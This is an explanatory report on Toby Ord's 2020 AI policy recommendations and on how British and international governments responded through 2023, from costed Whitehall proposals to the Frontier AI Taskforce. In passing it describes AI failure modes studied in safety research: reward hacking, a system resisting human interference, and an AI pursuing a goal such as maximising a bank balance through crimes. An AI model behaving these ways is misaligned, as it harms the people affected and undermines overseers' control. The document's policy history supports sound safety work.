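# The 2020 calls for public AI safety research and international AI governance, and what governments did

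## What The Precipice asked governments to do about AI

*The Precipice: Existential Risk and the Future of Humanity*, by the Australian philosopher Toby Ord, is a book about risks that could destroy humanity's future and how they might be reduced. It came out in Britain on 5 March 2020 and in the United States on 24 March. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in six and attributes more than half of that risk to artificial intelligence. An appendix lists about fifty recommendations for policy and research, four of them on AI. Over the following six years, governments set up institutes to test AI models, held summits on AI risk and funded AI safety research. To judge how far these steps matched the requests Ord and his allies made, and how far those requests caused them, it is first necessary to establish exactly what the requests were.

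Ord was then a senior research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute, a centre at the University of Oxford that the philosopher Nick Bostrom ran from 2005 until it closed in 2024. Ord's earlier work on global health and poverty led him to found Giving What We Can, a society whose members had by 2020 pledged more than $1 billion to the charities they judged most effective. Effective altruism, the movement that uses evidence and reasoning to choose how to do the most good, grew partly out of the society. The movement provides much of the money and many of the staff for work on existential risk.

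An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent destruction of humanity's potential. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would therefore count, but a disaster that killed most people would not if the survivors could rebuild. Concern about existential risk is associated with longtermism, the ethical view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. But people don't need to be longtermists to accept Ord's recommendations, because if the danger this century is anywhere near one in six, those now alive have reason enough to want it lower.

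### How Ord reaches one in ten

The figure for AI is the product of two guesses. Ord explained them in March 2020 on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity within effective altruism, in an interview by Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*. He gave about a 50% chance that people build something more intelligent than humanity within the century. If they do, he gave about an 80% chance that humanity comes through the change still in charge of its future, which leaves 20% for the bad outcome:

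0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, or one in ten.

He calls this danger "unaligned" AI. AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. In *Boosting R&D spending on extreme risks will make Britain safer*, Ord, Mercer and colleagues described alignment research as the search for training procedures and objectives that will cause a system to learn what people want it to do.

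Ord's 50% estimate for the arrival of smarter-than-human AI this century is better supported than his 20% estimate for losing control of it. For the first, he could point to surveys in which both AI experts and the general public gave roughly even odds. For the second, he cited no survey and relied on the people trying to solve alignment, who found it extremely difficult and were not very hopeful. By his own count they numbered in the dozens, and people who choose such work probably thought the problem was serious before they began. AI researchers as a whole were less worried. In a 2017 survey, their median estimate was a 5% chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome from human-level AI, a quarter of Ord's figure for the same step.

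In the book, Ord allows that each of his estimates, including the one in ten for AI, could easily be three times too high or too low. He told Wiblin and colleagues that someone who put the risk from AI at 2% would not really be far from his view, since so much rests on judgement, and that the right course of action would be much the same. A government could therefore think Ord badly wrong about the odds and still have grounds to act, which may matter more for policy than the estimate itself.

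Such a large danger should deter developers, and Ord granted that the risk might shrink as it became more obvious, but he did not think this would be enough. States had built nuclear arsenals knowing what the weapons could do, because the threat of mutual destruction served their strategy. He also expected developers to disagree about the odds. If some think a system has a 50% chance of going wrong, others 20% and others 2%, those who think it is 2% will go ahead, encouraged by commercial or military pressure. One laboratory's caution cannot prevent this, so the argument supports governance as well as research.

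Ord expected little of governments. He reasoned that Britain has about 1% of the world's people, so its citizens receive only about 1% of the benefit when their government lowers existential risk. The government may therefore underspend on reducing that risk by a factor of a hundred, even before counting the benefit to future generations. States have spent decades arguing over who should act first on climate change, even though its cause is fairly clear. The argument about AI is much harder to follow, and Ord doubted that the world's political processes would handle it well.

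In *The Precipice Revisited*, a February 2024 talk, Ord reconsidered the estimate. The threat described in his book came from agents that learn by trial and reward to win games and reach goals. Language models, which had since come to dominate the field, did not directly fit that description. He called the overall picture on AI "mixed" and did not give a new number.

### Four items on AI and a few more

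In Appendix F of The Precipice, Ord lists four recommendations under "Unaligned Artificial Intelligence". The first is to "foster international collaboration on safety and risk management". The second is to explore options for the governance of advanced AI, meaning the laws, institutions, standards and agreements that shape how AI is built and used. Ord also recommends two kinds of technical research, one on aligning advanced AI with human values and one on further aspects of the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at least as capable as a person across the full range of mental tasks. His examples of these further aspects are secure containment, which would keep such a system from acting outside a closed environment, and tripwires, which would raise an alarm or shut the system down when it did something dangerous.

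Some of the twelve items under "General" also apply to AI. Ord proposes exploring new international institutions for reducing existential risk, "both incremental and revolutionary". He writes that each major world power should have a senior government post responsible for registering and responding to existential risks that are realistically foreseeable in the next twenty years. He also proposes investigating whether deliberately or recklessly imposing extinction risk should be made an international crime.

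Four items is not many for the risk that Ord ranks highest. Michael Aird, who wrote about existential risk on the Effective Altruism Forum, compared the length of the lists with the size of the risks in notes from April 2020, which he later posted as *Thoughts on Toby Ord's policy & research recommendations*. With AI and engineered pandemics added, the comparison looks like this:

| Risk | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years | Items in Appendix F |
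|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 4 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 6 |
| Other human-made risks, such as lasting dystopia or nanotechnology | 1 in 50 | 0 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 7 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 8 |
| Asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars | 1 in 10,000 | 10 |

The risks Ord rated higher mostly got fewer recommendations. Aird guessed that one row was empty because Ord found it far less clear what, concretely, anyone should do there, and wanted to list only things people could act on. The same may well be true of AI. Astronomers know which comets they have not yet catalogued, and arms control has treaties that lapse on known dates. In 2020, the study of advanced AI had few such specific targets for action.

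### What the loose wording does

None of the four AI items specifies a sum of money, a deadline or a body that should act. They also aren't clearly addressed to governments, since universities and companies can do alignment research, and people at a seminar can explore options for governance.

Ord is far more specific elsewhere in the same appendix. The Biological Weapons Convention had four employees in 2020, and Ord wants its budget raised from $1.4 million to $80 million, with more staff to match and the power to investigate suspected breaches. He also wants the United States and Russia to renew New START, a nuclear arms treaty due to expire in February 2021, and the United States to rejoin the Paris Agreement on climate. Anyone can check whether these things have happened. The proposal for a senior official is nearly as easy to check and is the most specific request that touches AI, but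 it appears outside the AI list.

The call to foster collaboration is worded so loosely that uptake is easy to claim and hard to disprove. Uptake here means that a government did what someone recommended, whatever its reason. Almost any intergovernmental meeting with safety on the agenda would count. Uptake had arguably begun before Ord published *The Precipice*, since 42 countries signed a text on safe and trustworthy AI in May 2019. A treaty with inspectors would satisfy the recommendation, and so would a non-binding communiqué, though the two would affect the risk very differently.

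Influence is a stronger claim than uptake, because it means that the government would not have acted, or not in that form or at that time, without the advocates. A specific request can make influence easier to detect. If states had raised the Convention's budget to $80 million, the figure would have been a clue that the idea came from Ord, though an imperfect one, because heLwanted to match the sister treaty on chemical weapons and others could have done the same calculation. A request as general as "perform technical research" provides no such clue. A ministry that funds alignment research may have got the idea from Ord, an AI company or its own scientists, and its announcement would read the same. Evidence of influence therefore has to come from who advised whom and when. More exact requests also help, and a year later Ord put sums of money on some of his in proposals to the British government.

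Ord kept mainly to research in the book, and where he did recommend policy he chose measures that were "not that outlandish". He told Wiblin and colleagues that it is very easy to create bad policy, and easier still for an academic to write something that only resembles policy and that no government could own or carry out. He added that many people who diagnose a big problem correctly then spend much less time on the remedy and promote the most obvious one. He also wanted the book to stand the test of time.

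This is a fair defence of caution, but it fits the AI items less well than the others. "Explore options for the governance of advanced AI" is close to the sort of advice Ord was trying to avoid, since no ministry could implement it. He made specific requests where a treaty or agency already existed to receive them, but for AI there was no underfunded convention he could point to.

In April 2020, Aird called the four AI items excellent and thought that a serious and readable book would lend them weight. He would have added research on what human values are and how they are structured, the mathematical study of how an ideal agent would reason, and further formal statement and criticism of the arguments for AI risk. He allowed that the technical items might already cover some of this, or that Ord might have seen no way to put it briefly enough for policymakers. On engineered pandemics, he asked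 why Ord wanted only more openness about laboratory accidents, when he could have called for stricter standards, enforcement and limits on the most dangerous experiments. Aird did not raise that question about AI, where it applies equally well. The four items would not oblige developers to do anything, such as test a model before release, report an accident or obtain a licence.

### What governments and funders were already doing

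Longtermists had put more specific research requests to a government four years earlier. In 2016 the White House invited comments on AI, and MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) reprints parts of the replies. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a Californian non-profit that works on alignment.) Bostrom, for the Future of Humanity Institute, named four topics that he called "shovel ready":

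- scalable oversight, or keeping a system to its intended behaviour when people can seldom check it;
- interruptibility, or removing its incentive to resist human interference;
- reward hacking, where a system takes its objective literally and reaches it in a destructive way;
- value learning, or working out what users prefer without asking them directly.

A research agency could have turned that into a call for proposals within weeks. Ord's two technical items are vaguer, and a lack of material cannot fully explain why.

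In its report, the White House said general AI was at least decades away and concluded that long-term worries about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". But it favoured investing in research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them.

Some people who did not share Bostrom's fears also supported public spending on AI safety. Stephen Smith, who answered the same consultation for the AAAI, a scientific society of AI researchers, wrote that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence. He still urged the government to fund a new discipline of AI safety engineering, arguing that loss of control over an automated system is a familiar engineering problem that AI makes faster and larger. Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI, then a young research company, told the White House that public funding could help to address alignment early. These replies make it harder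 to credit longtermists alone for later government research programmes, since a minister could have adopted the same policy on either man's advice.

By 2019 the US government's plan for AI research had a passage on long-term safety and value alignment, which called for work on confining systems during evaluation and on systems that infer what their users value. So two of Ord's four items were US policy on paper before he published them. But the funding went to more immediate problems, and the programmes that US defence and intelligence agencies announced in late 2018 and early 2019 dealt with attackers who deceive or tamper with AI systems.

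Ord estimated that the world spent in the order of $100 million a year on reducing existential risk, which Ord and colleagues said was less than people spend on ice cream. *The Precipice* put the figure for AI alone at $10 million to $50 million in 2020, according to McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, last updated in January 2025. McAleese also gives estimates of about $9 million for 2017 and about $40 million for 2019. These two come from different organisations with different methods, so the fourfold rise between them is only a rough guide to growth.

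The $40 million is the best documented of these figures, but it is still a rough estimate. It comes from 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021) and covers only donors who give as part of the effective altruism movement. It is mainly a three-year average of grants by Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025), the largest funder of longtermist work on AI safety. 80,000 Hours added a share of the $30 million a year it guessed came from other donors, dividing that money among causes by impression. AI received a tenth of the movement's $416 million, while global health received 44%. AI had a larger share of people, with about 430 of the roughly 2,300 highly engaged members working on it in some way.

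Those donors also gave about $41 million for biosecurity and $11 million for other global catastrophes. Including AI, they gave $92 million, close to Ord's total for the entire world. Both totals are rough and may not count the same things, but their closeness suggests that hardly any public money met Ord's definition of work on existential risk in 2020. A looser definition that included the American programmes against deception and tampering would raise the starting figure for government spending and make later spending look like less of a change.

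Governments had done more on governance, but for other reasons. On 22 May 2019 the OECD, then an organisation of 36 mostly wealthy countries, adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI. Its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) aimed to foster innovation and trust while ensuring respect for human rights and democratic values. Under the original text, AI systems must be "robust, safe and secure" throughout their life cycle. CR International's *OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence adopted & inspirational for G20* reported that an expert group of more than 50 people from governments, business, universities, trade unions and civil society guided the drafting. Agence Europe's *OECD adopts recommendation on ethical dimension of artificial intelligence* (2019) noted that the United States signed but China did not. A month later the G20 leaders, including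 China's, welcomed principles drawn from the recommendation.

The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) began on 15 June 2020, three months after the book was published, but the plan for it predated the book. FCC Singapore's *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members* traces it to the international panel on AI that Canada's Justin Trudeau and France's Emmanuel Macron announced before the G7 summit of June 2018. The founders were the European Union and fourteen countries, including Britain, the United States and India but not China. GPAI's *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) set four themes for its expert groups: responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. None of the four groups was devoted to loss of control over advanced AI.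 The urgent task for the first months was to find uses for AI against Covid-19.

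## Costed proposals to the British government, 2020 to 2022

Britain entered its first Covid-19 lockdown in the month that Ord published *The Precipice*. The pandemic gave people who worried about rare disasters an example that every minister remembered. Over the next two years, Ord and his allies argued that the government should prepare for extreme risks in general, not only the next pandemic, and they made their requests on AI as part of that case. This time they named departments, civil service grades and sums of money, so readers can compare most of the requests with what the government did.

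### A parliamentary inquiry into risk

Parliament already had a small lobby for long-term interests. Tildy Stokes and Natalie Jones, two Cambridge students, registered the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations in October 2017, with support from their university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. An all-party group is a club of MPs and peers who share an interest, with formal status in Parliament but no powers or public money. In Cargill and John's *The Long View* (2021), a book of essays on policy and philanthropy, Sam Hilton writes that a £28,000 grant from two effective altruist funders paid him to run the group from March 2019. Over the next thirteen months, the group cost £38,000 and grew from 23 parliamentarians to 75.

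When the pandemic came, the group asked for a House of Lords committee on risk. The Lords appointed one in October 2020, and Hilton calls this the group's one significant success. He was writing to show donors what a little funding can do, so he had a motive to claim the credit, and in 2020 peers had reason enough to examine the country's disaster planning without being asked. Baroness Neville-Rolfe, a minister, later gave his account some support. In a January 2023 debate, she described the committee's report as "fathered—or perhaps grandfathered" by Lord Rees (Parallel Parliament, *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)*, 2023). Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal and a co-founder of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, was an officer of the all-party group and then a member of the committee.

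### Three lines of defence

The committee called for evidence on 23 December 2020. Ord's *Three lines of defence*, published by Parliament as RSK0033, is dated 27 January 2021. Ord repeated his estimate of one in six and argued that the government was poor at seeing dangers it had not faced before. In the 2017 National Risk Register, the public list of threats to the country, the government had said that a new infectious disease might kill up to 100 people. Officials had prepared for influenza and had no plan for a lockdown. Ord took this criticism from a paper by Hilton and Caroline Baylon, the two people the grant had paid to work for the all-party group.

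His remedy came from private companies, and from finance in particular. In a "three lines of defence" system, the people who run an activity manage its risks from day to day. A separate risk office checks that they do so, and an independent body audits the whole arrangement. Ord priced a version for Whitehall:

| Part of the system | Staff | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Eight Risk Ownership Units inside departments | 24 | £2.08 million |
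| Deputy National Security Adviser for extreme risks, with an Office for Risk Management | 11 | £999,000 |
| National Extreme Risks Institute, outside government | 13 | £1.02 million |
| Fund for the first reforms | – | £4.14 million |
| Ord's total | 48 | £8.26 million |

(The rows add up to slightly less than the total, which is Ord's own figure.)

One of the eight proposed units was an Artificial Intelligence Risk Unit in the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy, then the business ministry. It would have had three officials: a head at £93,753 a year, including pension and office costs, and two coordinators at £82,821 each, about £260,000 in total. One coordinator would have dealt with the Office for Risk Management and the other with the rest of the ministry. The unit would therefore have been too small to do its own research. Its job would have been to get AI safety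 research funded, track progress in the field and bring technical experts into government.

Ord asked for almost exactly the same sum, £259,000, for a unit on extreme climate change as for the AI unit, although he thinks AI is a hundred times more likely to cause an existential catastrophe. He seems to have priced the units by the number of coordinators each would need. But AI accounted for more than half of the fund for first reforms, £2.19 million of £4.14 million. Including the AI unit, AI's share of the whole package was about 30%, much more than its share of the recommendations in the book.

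The proposed Deputy National Security Adviser was a more detailed version of the senior official Ord had called for in *The Precipice*, with a salary of £120,000 and a list of duties. The Adviser would take charge of the National Security Risk Assessment, the government's confidential ranking of threats and hazards, and hold departments to account for their plans. Ord wanted someone very senior and independent of politics, who would report to both the Cabinet Secretary (the head of the civil service) and an outside chair.

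Ord also wrote that philanthropists might contribute around £5 million, and that he and his colleagues had identified three possible sources. About twenty experts had expressed interest in working in the new bodies. The £5 million would have covered the running costs of all three lines for more than a year, which made the plan cheap to try, but donors with firm views about which risks matter would have helped pay for the officials who rank those risks. *Proposal for a New 'Three Lines of Defence' Approach* (Ord, 2021), the version his institute published later that year, kept the costs, replaced the Deputy National Security Adviser with a Chief Risk Officer, and left the private money out of the summary.

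### Future Proof and its prices

By then Ord was working with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank set up for this kind of lobbying. Angus Mercer, a former adviser at the Department for International Development, ran it with Sophie Dannreuther, a former strategy consultant in the Cabinet Office. The Centre began as Alpenglow and was active by August 2020, when Hilton listed it among the organisations his group had helped. It aims to make the world more resilient to extreme risks, such as those from pandemics and new technologies, and works from Whitehall, close to the officials it hopes to persuade. It put its case to them repeatedly. For example, *Extreme Risks and The UK National Resilience Strategy* (Ord, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Mercer, 2022) discussed AI and biosecurity while the government was still preparing that strategy.

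The Centre's main statement came in June 2021. Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther (2021), in *Future Proof*, gave the government a list of actions for the next twelve months, with prices intended for that year's spending review. Jess Whittlestone of Cambridge, Markus Anderljung of Oxford and Jade Leung, then at OpenAI and later in a government post, contributed the chapter on AI. Five of the requests bear on the subjects of Ord's original four:

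- free computing power for researchers working on AI safety or on socially beneficial uses of AI, at about £35 million a year;
- better tracking of progress in AI, at £600,000 a year;
- more technical experts in government, at £1.5 million a year;
- a commitment to keep AI out of the command, control and communications of nuclear weapons, with no price;
- more public money for AI safety research, also with no price.

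Two further requests dealt mainly with defence equipment. One was for stress tests of AI systems throughout their working lives, and the other was for a new official definition of lethal autonomous weapons.

The argument for free computing was that many advances in machine learning required more computing power than universities could afford. Companies could afford it, so research leaned towards their short-term aims, and leading academics left for industry, leaving fewer people to train the next generation. A public fund would let outsiders study large models and check commercial ones. Ord had been unable to price this idea in January, but in June it was the largest item in *Future Proof*, at roughly two-thirds of the annual cost of all the proposals. Safety researchers would have shared the money with people working on medical diagnosis and energy use.

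Ord and colleagues wanted either a new body for tracking or a bigger budget for an existing one, so that ministers would not always be reacting to events. They proposed recruiting experts through a British equivalent of TechCongress, an American scheme that places technologists with legislators. They also wanted permanent technical posts in departments such as defence, and training for existing civil servants modelled on the Treasury's scholarships in economics. On nuclear weapons, they argued that automation would raise the risk of an accidental launch without a matching benefit. They wanted the Ministry of Defence to work out how to make a credible promise not to automate, make it, and then seek an international agreement.

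The research request covered four fields. Ord's evidence had illustrated the first, alignment, with a system told to maximise the money in a bank account, which might commit crimes to do so. Robustness means that a system still behaves as intended on inputs unlike those it learned from, including inputs designed to fool it. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model, so that people can judge when to trust it. Assurance is the search for ways to show that a system is safe enough for high-stakes uses such as defence, where traditional testing methods do not work well on deep learning.

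This was more precise than "perform technical research", but the Treasury still had no sum to approve in a spending review, because *Future Proof* gave no figure for the request closest to the main concern of Ord's book. In January he had left the costing to a research unit that did not yet exist. The published estimates were also rough. Between January and June, the estimate for a new authority to regulate software in defence systems rose from £538,000 to £5 million a year.

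The examples of safety research that might use the free computing also changed. In January, Ord's were interpretability and interruptibility. By June they were transparency, privacy, accountability, technical robustness and fairness, which most people in AI policy already supported. The alignment request remained, with a warning that a very capable system pursuing the wrong goal could take harmful actions. Ord and colleagues also told ministers that safety research would make Britain more competitive, because states and companies would want to buy systems they could trust. Both longtermists and trade ministers could support the programme on those terms, which probably helped its chances but makes the source of any later policy harder to identify.

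Some of the ideas were already circulating in the United States. Congress had ordered a study of a shared computing resource for researchers, and in March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had recommended creating one. The commission also wanted the US government to affirm publicly that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Ord and colleagues cited these precedents, which strengthened their case and also gave British officials another source for the ideas.

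### What became of the AI requests

By the end of 2022, the government had funded none of the five requests in the form proposed. The table also includes the two main posts from Ord's evidence.

| Request | Price in January 2021 | Price in June 2021 | Position at the end of 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free computing | Not costed | £35 million | Promise to assess the value of research infrastructure |
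| Progress tracking | £570,000 | £600,000 | Promise to monitor progress better |
| Technical experts | £1.62 million | £1.5 million | Promise to evaluate expertise in government |
| No AI in nuclear command | No cost | No price | Narrower pledge on human control |
| AI safety research | Not costed | No price | No dedicated programme |
| AI Risk Unit | £260,000 | Not priced separately | No unit, but a similar task for the Office for AI |
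| Senior official for extreme risks | Part of £8.26 million | Part of £8.3 million | Deferred, then a head of resilience |

The government's first relevant statement came in March 2021 with the Integrated Review, a ten-year plan for security, defence, development and foreign policy. It promised a national resilience strategy that would cover "low-probability, catastrophic-impact" events and announced an outside review of how officials assess risks. Ord and colleagues welcomed both but thought the document "surprisingly light on AI". Ord had submitted his evidence to the Lords only seven weeks earlier, too late to have shaped much of such a large review. But he also advised the Prime Minister's Office and the Cabinet Office at some point before June 2021, so he may have influenced it through private conversations.

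Six months later, on 22 September 2021, the UK Government published its *National AI Strategy*, a ten-year plan to make Britain a "global AI superpower". Most of it concerned investment, skills and adoption, but the government also said it took "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. Five years earlier, the White House had concluded that such worries should have little effect on current policy.

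The strategy also instructed the Office for AI, which the business and culture ministries ran together, to coordinate work across government on long-term AI safety and risks. This work would include evaluating technical expertise in government and the value of research infrastructure. The government also promised to monitor progress in AI in a "more precise and timely" way. The three AI requests that *Future Proof* had priced highest were for expertise, infrastructure and monitoring. Less than four months before the strategy came out, *Future Proof* had asked ministers to include extreme risks in it.

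This is the best evidence from these years that the advocates affected policy on AI. The passage covers the same subjects as *Future Proof* and came after it, and Ord and Hilton both had contact with officials. Hilton reported in 2020 that his group had supported civil servants working on AI policy. This does not prove that whoever drafted the passage used *Future Proof*. Officials could have found similar ideas in the American commission's report, and the phrase "non-aligned" was common among researchers at AI companies, including London-based DeepMind.

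The passage committed the government to very little. *Future Proof* had asked for computing power and, according to the January costings, about sixteen new specialists. The government promised only to consider whether research infrastructure was valuable and to evaluate its existing expertise, without giving a sum or a date for either. Alignment research fared worst, with no programme of its own, and AI safety received no large public funding until 2023.

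*Future Proof* recommended keeping AI out of nuclear command altogether, which the government partly followed. In its Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy of June 2022, the Ministry of Defence undertook to keep Britain's nuclear weapons under human political control, whatever use it made of AI in its strategic systems. The ministry's wording still allows AI to sort the warnings that reach the people who decide, and a false alarm at that stage could lead to an accidental launch.

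*Future Proof* also proposed that Britain lead calls for a Treaty on the Risks to the Future of Humanity, an idea of the lawyer Guglielmo Verdirame. Britain did not take it up. The closest international response was *Our Common Agenda*, which the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, published in September 2021. He proposed an envoy for future generations, regular UN reports on global risks and a Summit of the Future. Ord's biography in *Future Proof* lists the United Nations among the bodies he had advised, but it does not say what he advised on or connect him with *Our Common Agenda*. Similar themes are not enough to credit him with any of that report's proposals.

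### Who should answer for extreme risks

The proposal for a senior risk official received the most thorough hearing. A House of Lords committee heard 85 witnesses, the last in June 2021, and received 99 written submissions. Its report, *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, came out on 3 December 2021. The committee found that the official risk assessment gave too little weight to unlikely but very damaging events, as Ord had argued, and that it was too secret for outsiders to challenge. It called for an Office for Preparedness and Resilience outside the ordinary departments, headed by a Government Chief Risk Officer.

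Ord and his colleagues had adopted the title "Chief Risk Officer" earlier in the year, but it is also a standard job title in large companies, so the committee could have found it elsewhere. Two members of the committee, Lord Rees and Lord Browne, had publicly endorsed *Future Proof*. Yet in the passage leading up to the recommendation, the committee credited the idea of an independent body to other people, including the statistician Sir David Spiegelhalter, the nuclear industry's Tim Stone and the former minister Sir Oliver Letwin. Letwin had endorsed *Future Proof* too, but the others were outside the longtermist network and had reached much the same view.

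The House of Lords committee proposed giving standards, analysis and auditing to one body, whereas Ord had separated the office that manages risk from the institute that audits it. The committee also defined extreme risk more broadly, to include events that do widespread damage and upset the government's strategic aims, even if their effects are only regional. A Chief Risk Officer could therefore have worked only on risks such as floods and power cuts, and not on human extinction.

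The government replied on 17 March 2022 in the Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks*. Ministers agreed "with the principle" of stronger accountability, but wanted to wait for an internal review of how government handles crises and for the Covid-19 inquiry before deciding on the office and the Chief Risk Officer. They rejected only two recommendations, neither of which Ord had asked for: a legal duty on operators of critical infrastructure to publish audited continuity plans, and pay for volunteers who miss work during an emergency.

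A disagreement about accountability lay behind the delay. Ord believed that a risk with no single owner gets neglected, because every department has something more urgent to do. The Cabinet Office worried that a central risk officer might weaken the accountability of the people who already manage each risk. Both effects are possible. To protect accountability, Ord and colleagues had proposed that ministers remain answerable for their own departments' risks and that the Chief Risk Officer hold them to it. They also suggested a cheaper option, giving the auditing role to the existing National Audit Office, though its staff would have lacked expertise in extreme risks.

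When the Treasury compares costs and benefits, it gives less weight to those further in the future, at a rate that starts at 3.5% a year. At 3.5%, £100 of damage avoided in thirty years counts as about £36 today. *Future Proof* asked for a lower rate, and the Lords committee agreed that the existing one discouraged spending on prevention. In its answer on spending, the Cabinet Office supported investment in resilience in principle and promised further work, but did not offer to change the rate.

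Ministers accepted more of the committee's recommendations on risk assessment. They agreed in principle to reform the National Security Risk Assessment and accepted many of the detailed changes. But they had announced a review of the assessment's methods before *Future Proof* appeared, and the Cabinet Office said it had identified many of the same improvements separately, through its own lessons from the pandemic and other reports. The government had an obvious interest in saying this, but Covid-19 had given officials ample reason to change the system, and it is hard to show that the advocates were needed on general preparedness.

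The government published its promised resilience strategy, the Resilience Framework, in December 2022, a year later than planned. In it the government announced a head of resilience and a UK Resilience Academy to train people in handling crises. A month later, in the debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023), a peer asked what progress ministers had made with the new post, which was meant to oversee departments' emergency planning and improve cooperation between them. Ord had wanted a central figure with similar oversight of departments, but he had specified that this person should care more about extreme risks than about short-term emergencies, which were the new official's main responsibility.

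## The £100 million taskforce and the Bletchley summit of 2023

At the start of 2023 the British government had no programme of AI safety research and almost no staff who could have run one. By the end of the year it had a team studying the most capable models, a permanent institute to house the team, and a declaration on the dangers of advanced AI signed by both the United States and China. Ministers funded the team from £100 million they had first announced for a different purpose.

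### Money for British AI

The government announced the taskforce in March 2023, in a refresh of the Integrated Review, its security and foreign policy plan. Two years earlier, Ord and colleagues had found too little about AI in the plan. The taskforce would work on foundation models, which are trained on huge amounts of text, images or other data and can do many different tasks. The best-known were the models behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released the previous November.

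The UK government announced the funding on 24 April in *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, wanted to secure "sovereign capabilities and broad adoption" of safe and reliable models. They planned to spend the money on infrastructure and on buying AI for public services, with the first pilots due within six months. They modelled the new body on the taskforce that had bought Britain's Covid-19 vaccines, and it would likewise report directly to the Prime Minister.

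The plan included safety from the start. Donelan called the safety and reliability of these systems the greatest capability Britain could develop, but she gave the commercial reason that people and businesses adopt a technology more readily when they trust it. Ord and colleagues had made much the same argument in *Future Proof*. The April announcement contains nothing about losing control of AI or officials testing a company's model before its release.

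### How the purpose changed

Public debate about AI had intensified by then. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with existential risk, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories included Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning. The laboratories did not pause, and no government required them to.

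Two months later, on 24 May, Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". The three executives agreed to work with the taskforce, which ministers still expected to improve public services.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of scientists and executives signed it, including the three whom Sunak had met the week before. His government had already endorsed the phrase "existential threats", though the statement may have hastened what followed.

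Sunak announced an international summit on AI safety while visiting the United States in June. Shortly before, Matt Clifford, the technology investor helping him set up the taskforce, had warned that AI could "kill many humans" within two years, as O'Callaghan reported in *UK sets up Frontier Taskforce to tackle AI's threats*. On 12 June, in his *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023), Sunak cited the £100 million as proof that Britain was spending more on AI safety than any other government. Seven weeks earlier, in April, he had presented the same money as a way to build and buy British AI.

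Six days after the speech, ministers appointed Ian Hogarth as chair. He was a technology investor who had co-written an annual report on the state of AI since 2018. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* put safety research first among his tasks. Hogarth described the field as "under-resourced even as AI capabilities have accelerated". He also agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them.

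In September ministers changed the name to the Frontier AI Taskforce. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the new name pointed to the systems that worried Hogarth's team most and away from the ordinary uses of AI in hospitals and schools. The official descriptions changed as follows:

| Date in 2023 | Occasion | Purpose in the government's words |
|---|---|---|
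| 24 April | Funding announced | "sovereign capabilities and broad adoption" |
| 24 May | Meeting with company heads | "advance approaches to AI safety" |
| 12 June | London Tech Week | "cutting edge safety research" |
| 18 June | Hogarth's appointment | "lead vital AI safety research" |
| 7 September | New name | "evaluate risk at the frontier of AI" |
| 2 November | Launch of the permanent institute | "prevent surprise to the UK and humanity" |

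The taskforce kept its original purpose as a smaller part of its work. In the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), a statement of 19 September, ministers told MPs that the taskforce would still "deliver public sector use cases" for frontier models. Some of the £100 million may therefore not have been for safety research, although Sunak described it all that way. Hogarth gave no spending figures in either of the progress reports he published that autumn.

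### The first eighteen weeks

Hogarth called the taskforce a start-up inside government, and his reports read like letters to investors. In the first, published on 7 September (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023), he wrote that when he arrived in June, the technology department had about 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar. Rajkumar had three years' experience and had interrupted his doctorate to join in April.

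Recruitment was the hardest part, because the government could not match what AI companies paid. Hogarth measured his progress by his researchers' combined years of experience with frontier AI, which rose from three to 50 in eleven weeks and to 150 by 30 October, when the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) published its second report. This measure is odd because a few veterans count for as much as many recent graduates, and he gave no headcount. Still, the department had gone from one specialist to a working team in a little over four months.

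Yarin Gal, a machine learning professor at Oxford, became research director, and David Krueger of Cambridge helped plan the research. Other recruits came from DeepMind, Microsoft and American safety organisations. In October Jade Leung joined from OpenAI. She had contributed to *Future Proof*, which had called for the government to hire technical experts like her. Rumman Chowdhury, who had led Twitter's work on machine learning ethics, joined to develop tests for social harms.

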